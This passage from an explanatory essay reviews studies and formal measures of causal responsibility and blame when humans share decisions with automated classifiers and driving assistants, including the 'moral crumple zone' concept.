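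Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system whose operator always makes the final decision. They conclude that a human's causal responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions. Authority, in the sense used earlier, does not guarantee a large share of causal responsibility, because an operator who can overrule a far better classifier has little reason to do so.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts by asking 60 students to inspect simulated factory products. Each product appeared as a bar, and defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green signal showed how one of two systems had classified the product. One system was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The experiment varied how much the lengths of good and defective bars overlapped, so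 that without help half the students were about as accurate as the weaker system and half about as accurate as the stronger one.

| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except when less accurate students used the accurate system. These students relied too much on their own judgment and did worse than if they had followed the signal. Their higher causal responsibility therefore reflected worse decisions, so a designer should not treat a high responsibility score as a goal in itself.

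The model's prediction is less obvious when a system weighs errors differently from its user. If the accurate system is tuned so strongly towards catching defects that it flags 65% of intact products, the predicted responsibility of a less accurate user rises from 12% to 73%. A blind spot system with many false alarms would similarly leave more of the judgement to the driver.

The students' ratings of their contribution closely followed the measured values. In the virtual reality driving study described earlier, George and colleagues expected drivers to feel more responsible the more often they took over and the further the car departed from the automation's path, but the data confirmed neither relation. One difference is that the students rated their contribution to a series of classifications, while the drivers rated how responsible they felt for the driving task, and those ratings could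 reflect their duty as well as their influence.

### Whom people blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad et al. (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. One party, human or machine, is the main driver, and the other is supposed to correct its mistakes. The second party either overrides the main driver's correct decision or fails to intervene when the main driver errs. Participants rated each party's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

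In their first study, Awad, Levine and colleagues had 786 participants in the United States. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average ratings, which combine blame with causal responsibility.

| What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrongly overrode the human | 19 | 84 |
| Human wrongly overrode the machine | 87 | 16 |
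| Human erred, machine failed to intervene | 78 | 53 |
| Machine erred, human failed to intervene | 73 | 57 |

When only one party made a mistake, people blamed that party, whether it was human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. They also blamed a machine less when it shared a mistake with a human than when it made the same mistake in a car with two machine drivers, where the blame ratings were about 68.

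Awad and Levine's later studies replicated the finding, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The human's average rating was about 17 points above the machine's in each of the first two studies. The difference was 11 points in a study of 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Even that last difference is more than chance would readily explain, but it only weakly supports their concern that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers.

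People also blame those who have no control. In the second study, the passenger of a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received an average rating of 33. On George and colleagues' measure, someone who cannot affect anyone else's options scores 0.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions (2026)* reviews several later studies of how people assign responsibility when vehicles are automated. In one, people assigned less responsibility to humans as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control, though some responsibility can remain even at high levels. In another, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. Beckers and colleagues reported in 2022 that people blame drivers of partly automated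 cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. These results show that perceived control matters when people assign blame, but they do not directly test the finding about shared mistakes.

### Blocked drivers and drivers who override

Another measure, from an earlier model that Douer and Meyer describe, helps with single events. It gives a party a causal responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action would change the outcome. If the action was decisive without any other changes, *N* is 0 and the party's responsibility is 1.

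The table applies it and FeAR to three crashes in the lane model. In the false-block case, a stopped vehicle is one step ahead, lane 2 is clear and the driver tries to change lanes. In the other two cases, the other car starts at *g* = −1 and draws level. FeAR scores the driver's effect on the other car and the assistant's effect on the driver. Here it counts safe actions, with "keep" as the driver's reference move and "allow" as the assistant's.

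| Event | FeAR | 1/(*N* + 1) | Closest blame ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False block, car hits stopped vehicle | Driver 0, assistant 1 | Driver 0, assistant 1 | Human 19, machine 84 |
| Driver uses "insist" against a correct block | Driver 0.33, assistant −1 | Driver 1, assistant 0 | Human 87, machine 16 |
| Driver changes lane, assistant fails to block | Driver 0.33, assistant 0 | Driver 1, assistant 1 | Human 78, machine 53 |

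In all three columns, the assistant is responsible when a false block prevents the driver from avoiding a stopped vehicle, and a driver who overrides a correct block bears more responsibility than the assistant. That driver's FeAR is only 0.33 because the lane change leaves the other car two of its three moves, and it would be the same if the other car had stayed back and nobody had crashed. The comparison with blame is loose because in Awad and Levine's stories, the party that wrongly overrides the other steers into a pedestrian.

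The measures differ most on the assistant that fails to block. FeAR gives the assistant a score of 0 if the assistant's norm is to allow lane changes and 0.5 if the norm is the safe rule. The other formula assigns full causal responsibility to the assistant, the driver and the other car alike, because a different choice by any one of them would have prevented the crash.

The two formulas also give different results for a driver who never tries to avoid the stopped vehicle while a false block is in force. FeAR still gives the assistant 1, because the driver had no safe action. The other formula gives the driver and the assistant 1/2 each, since both would have had to act differently. Unless the car records attempted actions, an investigator cannot distinguish this driver from the one who tried to change lanes.

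If the assistant rightly stops a driver from changing lanes, the driver causes no harm and has a causal responsibility of 0. People may still blame the driver for not looking, because blame can depend on what someone tried to do.

Giving the driver an override makes the assistant look less responsible. In the false block, "insist" would have been a safe action, so the assistant's FeAR falls from 1 to 0.5, or to 0 if one counts distinct safe outcomes. But the override is of little use to a driver who cannot tell a false block from a correct one. If liability falls on whoever could have prevented the crash, such a driver might have to pay damages for the assistant's error. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.
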